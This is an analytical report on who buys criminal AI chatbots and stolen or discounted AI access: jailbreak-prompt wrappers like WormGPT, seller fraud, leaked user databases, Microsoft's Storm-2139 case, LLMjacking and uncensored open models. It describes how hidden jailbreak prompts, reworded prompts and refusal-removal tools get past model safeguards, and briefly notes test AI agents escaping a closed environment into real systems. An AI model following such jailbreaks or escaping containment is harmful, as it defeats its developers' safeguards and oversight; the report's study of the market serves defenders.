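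Wrappers are probably a smaller share of these services than the teardowns suggest. A wrapper is easier to expose because its supplier may appear in its code or keep records, while a seller who runs a downloaded model can leave much less to find. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes one service of the second kind, Nytheon AI, whose operators combined several open models with a long hidden prompt. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found uncensored models inside hundreds of malicious applications.

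### Sellers who cheat their customers

Talos, Cisco's security research group, tried to buy FraudGPT from its seller on Telegram. After a long negotiation, the seller provided a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a "crack" to get past FraudGPT's own login page. Talos concluded there was no working product, and several other people said the same seller had cheated them.

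Lin and colleagues paid for at least ten services. Three never delivered, and those were among the more expensive ones. BlackhatGPT was the most expensive of all. This sample is too small to estimate how common fraud is. The seller of DarkBERT refused to deal with the researchers after they asked what it could do. Genuine customers would surely ask the same thing, so they may find it hard to check a product before paying.

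A cheated buyer can't go to the police, and cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse. The market seems to fit economists' theory of markets in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. Free trials are one way for a seller whose product works to stand out. According to Paubox, an email company, MessiahGPT lets people ask 50 free questions without registering.

Other sellers deliver a chatbot but lie about what it is. Xanthorox's customers paid $300 a month for a system sold as private, but at least some of what they typed went to Google. Luciferus advertises different prices in different places, possibly out of carelessness.

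### What the products suggest about the customers

The obvious customer for a wrapper is someone who can't write a jailbreak or run a model, or doesn't want to. Much of what the researchers found supports this. Lin and colleagues found that the output of paid services could be very similar to that of public jailbreak prompts. EscapeGPT's hidden prompt resembled one on a public website. Sancho and colleagues got Xanthorox's prompt by asking for it, as ThreatDown did with Kriminal's. A customer experienced in jailbreaking could have worked out what was behind the product and stopped paying for it.

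Some criminal chatbots are free but take a little work to set up. Unit 42 got one of them, KawaiiGPT, running in under five minutes on most versions of Linux. Its developer reported just over 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week. At about the same time, WormGPT 4, which cost $50 a month, had 571 subscribers on its Telegram channel. Channel subscribers aren't customers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but free products don't seem to have taken the whole market. Even five minutes of setup at a command line may be too much for some people. Sophos found forum users asking each other for help with basic setup and access, and Rapid7 lists tools for novices as one of the main families of criminal AI.

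Alternatively, the customers may be competent and pay for convenience. A professional fraudster could hire a programmer or learn to write jailbreaks, but would have to keep replacing jailbreaks that stop working and accounts that get closed. For a business, $99 a month is a small expense. Some of the offerings make sense only for such customers. Kriminal can be connected to professional coding tools, and it sells background reports on individuals for 55 to 90 cents and cryptocurrency tracing for 12 cents. Luciferus offers to set up a private model trained on the buyer's own data, at a price that depends on the job.

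Buyers may also want anonymity, since the wrappers take cryptocurrency and don't ask for identification. This probably explains some purchases, but the protection is poor. The seller may be able to read what customers type, and so can the model's developer. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a reseller of Claude access who sees every customer's prompts. A professional who cares about secrecy has good reason to run a model privately rather than use an anonymous criminal's server. The promise of anonymity therefore appeals most to people who believe the adverts, who are more likely to be beginners.

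Some customers may not be criminals. Sancho and colleagues suggest that Xanthorox, which has a flirtatious persona and discusses sex and violence, could attract people who enjoy such conversations. Kriminal's mid-priced plans add role-play and image generation, and even its cheapest paid plan includes a "conspiracy" mode. These features seem more useful to curious users and people looking for sexual content than to someone running a phishing campaign.

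Most people who pay $10 or $50 a month probably can't do the work themselves, since much the same thing is available free. Buyers of expensive plans and custom work are more likely to be paying for convenience. But a product's features show only which customers the seller hopes to attract. None of these researchers watched a real customer use one of the products, and a beginner and a busy professional could both buy the same $35 plan.

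Only the seller needs to know how to jailbreak a model. One competent person can write a prompt that hundreds of others use without understanding it. Making jailbreaks harder to write will stop many people from writing their own, but it won't stop those who can pay someone else to do it.

### What the model's provider can see

A provider could shut down a wrapper by finding its hidden prompt among the requests it receives, but the seller can respond by rewriting the prompt, and one seller had already done a rewrite within days. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich expects a cat-and-mouse game.

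Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. But Xanthorox had been advertising openly since February 2025, and Google's statement that it had investigated "claims about Xanthorox" suggests that outsiders drew its attention to the service. A provider may have all the evidence in its records and still not know to look for it. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Poe and FlowGPT in autumn 2023, but 87 of the 125 malicious chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available the following March.

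The risk of discovery also makes wrappers less useful. Xanthorox's switch for internet access never worked, so customers couldn't use it to research a target online, and it lacked information about fairly recent security flaws. Its maker threatened to close the account of anyone who used it to build phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues think the maker deliberately withheld internet access because Google might have noticed a customer browsing malicious websites. They argue that any wrapper operator has to be careful about what customers do, and that more detailed criminal requests are more likely to attract attention. If they are right, monitoring by the model provider limits what a wrapper can safely offer even before anyone shuts it down.

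This limit is not absolute, since Kriminal offers live web search through a separate supplier. But xAI can act without seeing the whole business. ThreatDown has published part of the hidden prompt, and a filter that searches for that text could find Kriminal's accounts without having to classify individual emails as phishing. The filter would work until the operators rewrote the prompt or moved to another supplier.

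## What leaked customer lists and a lawsuit show about paying users

Customer records are better evidence of who buys than adverts or forum posts, because they come from people who signed up. In the one leak with a published count of payers, about one registered user in 20 had paid, and the product was so poor that most of those customers were probably beginners. Such records rarely show what people did with their purchase. A Microsoft lawsuit describes what a few users did, and most of them had made sexual images of celebrities.

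### A service with 200 paying customers

In December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg published *ИИ и кибербезопасность 2027* ("AI and Cybersecurity 2027"). Part of it examines the leaked source code of the service with about 200 paying customers among more than 4,000 registered users. CNews, a Russian technology news site, identifies the service as one of the later WormGPTs.

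The service ran on Mistral-7B, a small model that is free to download. Открытые системы reports that a hidden prompt told the model to act as an AI without limits, and that it drew its answers from public cybersecurity articles. The adverts had also promised automatic port scanning (checking a computer for open connections) and viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but the analysts found that neither function existed.

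Customers were therefore paying for something they could have run on a good gaming computer. A professional would soon have noticed that the port scanner was missing. Most of the 200 customers were probably beginners or curious people, although a few professionals may have paid and left disappointed.

Oleg Skulkin, who runs BI.ZONE's threat intelligence portal, also thinks beginners are the main customers for such services, though he is giving an expert's impression rather than a count. With a ready-made product, they don't have to get around a model's restrictions or set up a model on their own hardware. Skulkin says ordinary subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month and premium ones $200 to $350, with the most expensive reaching $1,000. Few beginners could afford $1,000 a month, so the most expensive subscriptions may have different customers, or few customers at all.

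Positive Technologies found sellers charging $60 to $700 for access to ordinary models presented as criminal AI. If this service charged prices in that range and each customer paid once, it took in $12,000 to $140,000. The lower figure is close to what the original WormGPT probably earned in two months of 2023.

Positive Technologies sells protection against cyberattacks, so it benefits when threats look serious. Its finding that this product was largely fake goes against that interest, which makes it easier to believe.

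The study also reviews 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks, where AI was more useful. Attackers used it to research targets, write malware, work through stolen data and extort victims. In five cases the model acted on its own or nearly so. Those five include legal searches for security flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into real systems, so not all of them were crimes. The 55 cases can't show how common such attacks are, because people are more likely to document the striking ones. But attackers who got this much help from AI probably didn't get it from a service like the one in the leak.

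### The alleged WormGPT leak of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, a member of BreachForums, a forum for stolen data, posted what they said was the full user database of a public website called WormGPT. The file supposedly covered more than 19,000 users and included email addresses, payment data and subscription details. SOCRadar, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes the claim in *Alleged Discord Exploit Sale & WormGPT Database Leak Detected*.

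The news site Cybernews examined a sample of the posted data, as Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say*. The sample listed each user's plan, currency and amounts paid, and it looked consistent with real user records. Cybernews also considered the poster credible enough that the claim was hard to dismiss. The sample is therefore probably genuine, but the operators of the WormGPT site did not confirm the leak, and the total of 19,000 is the poster's own figure.

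According to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), the website has no verifiable connection to the developer of the 2023 product. It also may not be the service that Positive Technologies studied, because that service had about 4,000 registered users and its leak consisted of source code.

Press reports have exaggerated WormGPT's customer numbers before. In July 2023, *WormGPT* (Dissent, 2023) repeated a report that the original WormGPT had gained more than 5,000 "active subscribers" within a week of launch. These subscribers had only joined a free Telegram channel, and WormGPT's creator claimed about 200 customers that August.

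Anyone with the full file from the 2026 leak could use its payment fields to see how many of the 19,000 paid, which plans they chose and how many renewed. Renewals would be especially useful, because someone who pays for a second month presumably got something out of the first. Neither SOCRadar nor Zimmermann gives these numbers, and applying the other service's 5 percent here would be a guess.

SOCRadar bought access from a site using the WormGPT name to see what customers get. It needed no technical knowledge to do this, and nobody vetted it. It paid in cryptocurrency and could use the chatbot on Telegram within about an hour. The chatbot wrote a program that records what a victim types, a working imitation of Google's login page, and ransomware that SOCRadar thought would hardly work. The keystroke recorder was a script that anyone could easily find online. SOCRadar calls WormGPT the cheap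 end of the market and says that some partly free alternatives do better.

### Who is behind a customer record

Even with a genuine customer list, we can't tell how many people used a service. One person can register several times, perhaps to get more free messages, and several people can share a paid account. Repeat sign-ups make the conversion rate, the share of registered users who ever pay, look too low. If everyone who never paid for the service in the Positive Technologies study had opened two accounts, the 3,800 unpaid accounts would belong to 1,900 people, and the conversion rate would be nearly 10%.

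People can also sign up with a throwaway address or somebody else's. Botcrawl's *WormGPT data breach* warns that a leaked email list does not automatically prove identity, intent or criminal behaviour. Zimmermann points out that blackmailers can still use such a list by matching its addresses to real names or social media accounts. Careful criminals have good reason to use false details or stay away, so the customers investigators can identify from a leak are likely to be the careless ones.

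Some customers buy in order to study the market. Lin and colleagues alone paid for at least ten services, and other researchers, journalists and police officers have similar reasons to buy. Twenty such buyers would make little difference among 4,000 registered users but would be a tenth of 200 paying customers. Press coverage probably increases their share. SOCRadar says that more than a hundred outlets wrote about the original WormGPT, and some readers of that coverage must have gone to look at it.

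Customers' skills vary too. SOCRadar reproduces a forum thread from July 2023 in which a potential buyer asked WormGPT's developer which model it used, what data had gone into it and how it handled errors. The developer answered openly. Someone who asks those questions isn't a complete beginner, but on a customer list they would look the same as a teenager who had seen WormGPT in the news.

The largest gap in payment records is what customers did after paying, so leaks that include users' requests are more informative. In September 2024, a leak from Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" website, exposed 1.9 million email addresses and users' requests for AI-made images, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach*. Many requests were highly sexual, and many described child exploitation.

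The Muah.AI leak contained 1.9 million addresses, about 100 times as many as the alleged WormGPT list. Muah.AI was not a criminal chatbot service, and not all of the addresses belong to paying customers. But if 1% of them belonged to people seeking illegal content, that would be about as many people as all the registered users on the WormGPT list.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using a customer's stolen access key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses. More stolen keys then appeared on an anonymous message board. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in February 2025, names four of them and describes what each defendant allegedly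 did. The details below are Microsoft's allegations in this civil case.

Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. Users did not have to write any code, because the creators wrote a simple program for requesting images and a relay that passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The keys belonged to Azure customers who had left them exposed online.

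The complaint itself groups creators and providers together:

| Alleged role | Defendants | Where they appear to live | What Microsoft says they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators and providers | Four named people | Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam | Built or ran the tools and had access to stolen keys |
| Creators and providers | Two unnamed people | Illinois and Austria | Had access to the relay software or ran a website for the network |
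| Users | Four people known by aliases | Not stated | Made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent |
| Users | Three unnamed people | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Gained unlawful access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules |

Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, without giving up the right to refile them, to avoid complicating possible criminal proceedings.

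Three of the seven users apparently wanted nothing that Microsoft prohibits. Like many buyers of resold access, they may have wanted a good image generator without paying full price. However, a feature Microsoft published in May 2025 says the complaint accuses ten users of making prohibited images. That number may come from confusing the users with the ten people in the original lawsuit.

The users who did make prohibited images were persistent. Microsoft's investigators found thousands of prompts written to get past its safeguards, which already included Azure's filter for sexual content. When a filter blocked a prompt, users reworded it, and they shared the methods that worked. They needed patience more than technical skill, since the creators had done the programming. Microsoft says it has since blocked the methods they used.

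The case can't show that most people who use stolen access want sexual images. Microsoft found the network because of such images, and the main program in the complaint requests images from DALL-E, which can't write malware or phishing emails. Three of the four named defendants also had relays for other companies' AI services, and Microsoft would not normally have records of what people requested through those relays.

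Seven users are also a very small sample. One of the anonymous emails sent to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users. If so, Microsoft sued about one user for every 500 on that relay. But the figure is weak evidence, because Microsoft suspects that network members sent several of these emails to shift the blame onto each other. Using a relay also doesn't prove that someone paid for it.

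Microsoft learned things about the network from the lawsuit that it couldn't have learned from its own systems. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members speculated about the defendants' identities, posted one creator's supposed real name and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Maurice Mason, an investigator at Microsoft, said members "started giving up information on each other". By May 2025, Microsoft was referring people in the United States and other countries to law enforcement for criminal charges.

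### AI messages on ransomware servers

Professional criminals are hard to find in any of these customer records, but other leaks show them using AI. In *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, Ahmed (2026) reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. Affiliates break into companies using a group's software and share the ransom with the group. The servers held the 8,257 AI messages, stolen login details and 46 versions of the software that locks victims' files.

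That is almost 1,200 messages per server, compared with about eight per active user in the figures that Kriminal's seller published. The comparison is rough, because several people may share a server and an AI agent can produce many messages from one instruction. Still, a few professionals may well use AI more than hundreds of subscribers to a cheap chatbot combined. If they use ordinary accounts or run their own models, they won't appear on any criminal chatbot's customer list.

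## What stolen and discounted AI accounts are used for

Most people who buy cheap access to mainstream AI models probably want the ordinary model, either for less money or in a country where it isn't otherwise available. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers rarely see what buyers type. A 2024 study that recorded the prompts found mostly sexual role-play. Some criminals also use stolen access for hacking, partly because the account is in somebody else's name.

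### How thieves get access

When someone logs in to a chatbot, the browser stores a session token that keeps them logged in. Programs instead use an API key, a long password linked to an account that is billed for everything they do. Anyone who copies a token or key can often use the account without logging in. Thieves collect them with infostealers, malware that copies whatever a browser has saved and can arrive with, for example, a doctored video game.

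Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines one batch of this stolen data, which a seller gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta, which sells login systems, concludes that most of the computers held tokens related to AI. This is true only if Google tokens count as related to AI, and a Google login opens Gmail as well as Gemini. Google tokens were on 4,144 of the computers (71%). Tokens for Anthropic, which sells little besides AI, were on 404 (7%). Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 had not yet expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for four AI services.

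Keys also leak from public code and hacked companies. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and says the attacks have led to large-scale theft of AI access.

Thieves have automated much of this work. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy machines. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each one on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, within ten seconds of taking it. The operator's script also searched for files where tools for Claude and OpenAI's models store their keys.

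Often one group steals AI access and another sells it to users. The security industry calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking", as in the title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, Google found that some groups break in, while others, which it calls "LLM Mixers", pool the stolen keys and charge customers to use them.

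One mixer, Jet Night, sold "unlimited" access to leading models for about $60 a month. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), reports that an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and that Jet Night's customers cost the victim nearly $1 million, enough to pay for about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to Jet Night. Customers with unlimited access have no reason to economise, so victims' bills are a very poor guide to how many buyers there are or how much they spend.

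### Free credits and fake sign-ups

Other resellers open many accounts and sell the free credit that cloud companies give new customers, so they don't need to steal anything from users. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes one such service, Poison Claude, which pools accounts that come with $100 of Amazon credit, sends each customer's request through one of them and charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price. Another service, Ecomagent, says it relies on the much larger credits that AI companies offer to startups.

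A configuration mistake exposed Poison Claude's own count of 881 users, 872 of them "active". Kirk, who works at Okta, takes this to mean that nearly 900 people were using the service, but "active" may only mean that an account hasn't been closed, since it would be very unusual for 99% of the people who ever signed up for a service to still be using it. Ecomagent's user count was also below 1,000. Okta found more than half a dozen such services and believes there are many more, with the Chinese-language ones operating on a much larger scale.

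Okta also studied sign-ups at a company that offers free trials of an AI video service. It logged more than 105,000 attempts from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address, and thinks bots probably made them. Okta's technical study dates the attempts from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, while Kirk says they happened within one month of 2026. The study may have the wrong year, which would mean about 3,500 attempts a day. Okta doesn't say how many succeeded. A few operators could have made all of them, so the figure is better evidence of automation than of how many people wanted accounts. The trials were also for video generation, which doesn't help someone write malware.

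### What the discounts suggest about demand

Google's researchers found the largest reported discount, with access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at up to 97% off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). The Chinese technology site was reporting on a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, published on 26 September 2026. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the AI company closes the first account.

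Most discounts are probably smaller than 97 percent. Okta gives a range of 70 to 90 percent, and Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that charges 40 to 60 percent less than the official price. SecurityBrief reports Google's finding that the average price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled during 2026. Thieves had plenty of new sources that year, so the increase suggests that demand grew faster than supply. However, official prices also rose, which makes stolen accounts worth more.

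### What decoy accounts recorded

Victims usually can't tell what thieves used their accounts for. By default, Amazon's logs don't include the prompts sent to a model or its answers, and KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that none of the victims investigated by the security company Permiso had turned on full logging. Permiso therefore turned on full logging in an Amazon account of its own and leaked a key to it.

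Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that the thief used the key to run a sexual role-play service, where customers could chat privately with AI characters. The Stack adds that customers paid for a subscription and that the operator used common jailbreak techniques to get past the models' filters. Some conversations involved child sexual exploitation or rape.

This is good evidence that some people will pay for sexual content that mainstream models refuse to write. It doesn't establish what share of stolen access goes to such content, because the prompts came from one operator's customers. If fraudsters had found the key first, the prompts would have been about fraud. The operator's customers may also not have known they were using a stolen key.

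Later decoy studies recorded more thefts but revealed less about what the thieves wanted. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Pillar Security set up to look like an unprotected AI server. It attracted 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, or about 875 a day, and led the researchers to the marketplace that sold access at 40 to 60 percent off.

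| Study | Period | What it recorded | What the thieves did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso | 2024 | Prompts and answers on a leaked Amazon key | Ran a sexual role-play service for subscribers |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 attack sessions | Looked for AI servers they could use, in some cases to resell access |
| hrbrmstr | Six days, August to September 2026 | 53 stolen credentials and attempts to use them | Tried them on Amazon's cheapest AI model |

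The designs explain much of the difference. Researchers who plant a fake credential can see that someone tried to use it, but no working model is behind it, so the thief gives up before typing anything that shows what they wanted. Even with a real key, the first visitor may only be checking what it is worth. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guides to the security of machine accounts, describes attackers who looked up an account's bills and available models and avoided sending prompts. To learn what the eventual customers want, researchers have to let the thief use a real model for a while. That costs money, and they may end up paying to generate the kind of material Permiso found.

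Permiso's findings are also two years old, and AI models have become far more useful for programming since then. Google saw demand rise for stolen accounts with the coding tools Cursor and Devin, and Poison Claude tells its customers how to connect Claude Code. If Jet Night's 500,000 requests produced the whole bill of nearly $1 million, each cost almost $2 on average. A chat message or a phishing email would normally cost far less, so customers may well have been giving the models long programming tasks. But this evidence doesn't show whether the programs were legal.

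### Criminals who use stolen access themselves

Some evidence directly links stolen accounts to crime. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. TechRadar describes a Google case in which an intruder installed a program that used an AI model to turn instructions into commands, then ran them on the victim's system. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports Google's finding that a group it calls UNC6780 steals logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminal groups.

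These buyers and users could matter more than thousands of people looking for a bargain, even if there are few of them. The cases don't show how common such buyers and users are, because security companies investigate intrusions and have little reason to write about someone who used a stolen account for homework.

State-backed groups may prefer to steal computing power rather than accounts. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a group Google links to China, runs downloadable models on hacked servers to avoid the monitoring that comes with a commercial model. The servers' owners pay for the computing. Hultquist said criminals also run models on hacked servers.

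### Price, location and secrecy

Buyers have three main reasons to want resold access, and they imply very different things about misuse.

The most common reason for buying stolen or discounted AI accounts is probably to save money. Unit 42 found that many users of "transfer stations", services that resell access to AI models, are developers who want cheap access. Many of the adverts are on ordinary Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao, and one offers Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for ¥32.9, or about $5. The Storm-2139 users who made nothing prohibited may have had the same motive. Someone who only wants a lower price doesn't need a jailbreak, but their purchase may help fund a crime against the account's owner.

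Other buyers live where the companies don't offer their models. Okta considers it highly probable that people in China are getting around regional restrictions. At the video service, the most common email provider was China's QQ, and some connections came through VPNs popular in China. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a bot operator can use QQ addresses and Chinese users may just want a free trial, as users elsewhere do. Still, the size of the Chinese-language market makes Okta's conclusion easy to believe.

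Unit 42 also warns that competing states can use transfer stations to train their own models on the answers of better ones. Techzine reports that attempts to extract knowledge from Google's models sometimes exceed 100 million prompts. One such customer could send more requests than all the hobbyists on a service combined, so the number of requests, like the victim's bill, is a poor measure of how many people are buying. Copying a model's answers is a serious problem for its developer, but most of the questions can be harmless.

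The third motive is secrecy. As with wrappers, customers can often pay in cryptocurrency without giving a name, and the AI company may see only the reseller's internet address. Kirk notes that stolen access makes it much harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source. But the reseller can read the prompts, and Okta cites reporting by the newsletter ChinaTalk that Chinese resellers earn an important part of their income by selling them.

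Of these three groups, only people hiding a crime and people seeking sexual content that the model would refuse to produce have much reason to also want a jailbreak. Even criminals often don't need one, since Hughes and colleagues found that they use Claude mostly for ordinary programming.

No source gives the share of buyers with each motive, but prices suggest that most buyers of ordinary access care about price. Sellers of this access compete by offering huge discounts. If most of their customers were paying for secrecy or fewer restrictions, they could charge more than the official price, as ReliaQuest's forum seller did with accounts meant for vetted security professionals. However, criminals will also take a discount when one is available.

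### What still works when the account isn't the buyer's

AI companies normally expect a ban to penalize the person who abused the account. When that person bought resold access, the ban instead penalizes the owner of a stolen account or no one, and the buyer may get a free replacement. Identity checks at sign-up also do little to stop someone using a stolen session, because the account's real owner has already passed them.

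Reselling also makes an account's history less informative. A pool can spread one customer's requests over many accounts and mix them with other customers' requests, so a suspicious pattern may never appear in any one account. An account with a bad history may also belong to an innocent company.

Sudden jumps in use are easier to notice. Jet Night's 500,000 requests in under eight hours averaged more than 17 a second. In a case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike and reported by Business Standard (2026), an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Spending limits can stop theft on this scale, but not a criminal who uses one stolen login for a few questions a day.

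A misuse classifier can still work, because a reseller has to send the customer's text to the model to get a reply. The request usually includes the earlier messages in the conversation, since the model needs them to continue. A question about making a pathogen spread more easily therefore looks the same whether it comes from a paying customer or through a stolen key. The classifier can still fail, as the filters did against the jailbreaks in Permiso's case, but the theft doesn't weaken it.

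Resale does more damage where a model should help some users but refuse others who make the same request. If a criminal has bought or stolen a vetted security tester's account and asks for attack code, the text of the request may not distinguish them from the tester.

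## Who downloads uncensored models and shares jailbreaks for free

Far more people get jailbreaks and uncensored models for free than buy them from criminals, so counts of paying customers miss most of the demand. Where researchers could study motives, most people wanted sexual content or entertainment, or were curious what a chatbot would do.

### How researchers found 11,598 uncensored models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing one and checking whether it refuses harmful requests takes at least 10 minutes, so testing them all on one machine would take over 13 years. Developers' descriptions of their models are also often incomplete. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes how to find uncensored models by instead tracing which models and training data each one was built from. A model is probably uncensored if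 its developer started from an uncensored model or trained it on a collection of harmful answers.

The researchers searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. They added models from a directory and from apps that seemed to offer unrestricted chat. This gave them 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. They built a graph with arrows linking each model or dataset to anything that developers made from it by training, merging or compressing. They labelled a small part of the graph: 1,218 models described as uncensored, 1,218 whose makers said they had done safety training, and 171 datasets.

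Software worked out the rest. It represented each point's description and ancestry as a long list of numbers, then updated that list using the point's neighbours:

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Here h(u) is the list for neighbour u, W is a table of weights, and α(v,u) is neighbour u's share of the attention. The shares add up to 1. The software learned from the labelled examples how to set the weights and shares, and used the updated list to calculate the probability that a model was uncensored. It classed 11,598 of the 17,104 as uncensored.

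The method correctly classified 98.85% of the labelled models held back for testing, compared with 74% for a simple search for words like "uncensored". Accuracy on the whole collection may be lower, because the labelled examples were fairly clear cases. Most of the uncensored ones carried an "uncensored" tag, and the safe ones came from companies and other official organisations.

As a further check, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 supposedly uncensored models and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models still refused about 31% of the requests, while 22 models classed as censored refused 77%. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of those about adult content, which is odd because many of them are meant for adult content.

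About three quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies, so the number of distinct models is nearer 3,000. Compression shrinks a model so it can run on an ordinary computer. A later count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found a similar split, with 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a free tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

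### What the downloads show

Twenty-five of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had more than a million downloads each, and Mistral-7B had nearly 20 million. These figures are weak evidence of demand for forbidden content. Mistral-7B is an ordinary model that its developer released without much refusal training, and most people who downloaded it presumably wanted a good free model to build on.

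The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, and the ten most popular models account for 85 million of those. Nine of the ten are general-purpose or coding models, and the other is Pygmalion, a role-play model with 3 million downloads. More than 90% of the models on the list had 10,000 downloads or fewer. Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model, because an automated system may fetch the same model many times, and one person can use a single copy for years unobserved.

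Removing these models from Hugging Face would probably do little to stop people getting them. The researchers found a third of the 11,598 models on five other hosting sites. 10a Labs found that three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies, which makes those accounts an obvious target for removal. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

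### What people build with them

Developers' own labels and the web apps built on uncensored models both suggest that sexual role-play is a much more common purpose than hacking. 10a Labs found the opposite in code published on GitHub.

| Where researchers looked | Sexual role-play or stories | Hacking or malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 3,446 of 11,598 labelled for role-play | 413 of 11,598 labelled for offensive cybersecurity |
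| Web apps, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 37 of 52 offered role-play | 10 of 52 |
| GitHub apps, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 14 of 229 | None |
| GitHub apps, in 10a Labs | 92 of 1,643 | 257 of 1,643 were cybersecurity tools |

The web app figures overstate the sexual share, because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only adult chatbots. The GitHub figures probably understate it, since people who publish code there are more likely to be interested in security tools. Legitimate testers could also use many of those tools.

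The two GitHub counts differ on how much of this is malicious. 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 apps (25%) as explicitly malicious. The earlier researchers put only 14 of 229 (6%) in that category, all of them for sexual role-play or stories, and thought most of the others had benign purposes. Hacking tools may have become more common between the two studies. But the 25% figure is quite uncertain, because 10a Labs relied on a single pass by GPT-5 without checking its labels against human judgement, while the earlier study required two people to agree. Many of the 1,643 apps may also have hardly any users, since they average only about seven "stars", GitHub's version of a like.

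*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also shows that free alternatives compete directly with paid ones. It found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty advertised apps. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for services like WormGPT, and one shared a finished script. Legal businesses compete too. According to 10a Labs, one company commissioned its own uncensored model and openly sells access for 20 cents per million tokens (very roughly 750,000 words).

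### Who shares jailbreaks, and why ordinary people use them

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) studied the first year of openly shared jailbreaks. It identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced about nine each, or roughly 18% of the total. A Reddit community devoted to jailbreaking had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts had posted a jailbreak there. As in the paid market, a small number of people write jailbreaks that many others can use.

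The five best of those prompts worked about 95% of the time on the ChatGPT models of 2023. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks shared online two years later, reports average success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. These numbers don't measure how much defenses improved, because the first covers only the best prompts and the others are averages. But they fit the complaints on criminal forums that public jailbreaks rarely work any more.

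Trying to get past a refusal is common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. Roughly 36% of the adults screened were weekly users, so that is about 9% of UK adults, or some five million people. Even if the true number is several times lower, it is far more than the number of registered users of any known criminal chatbot service.

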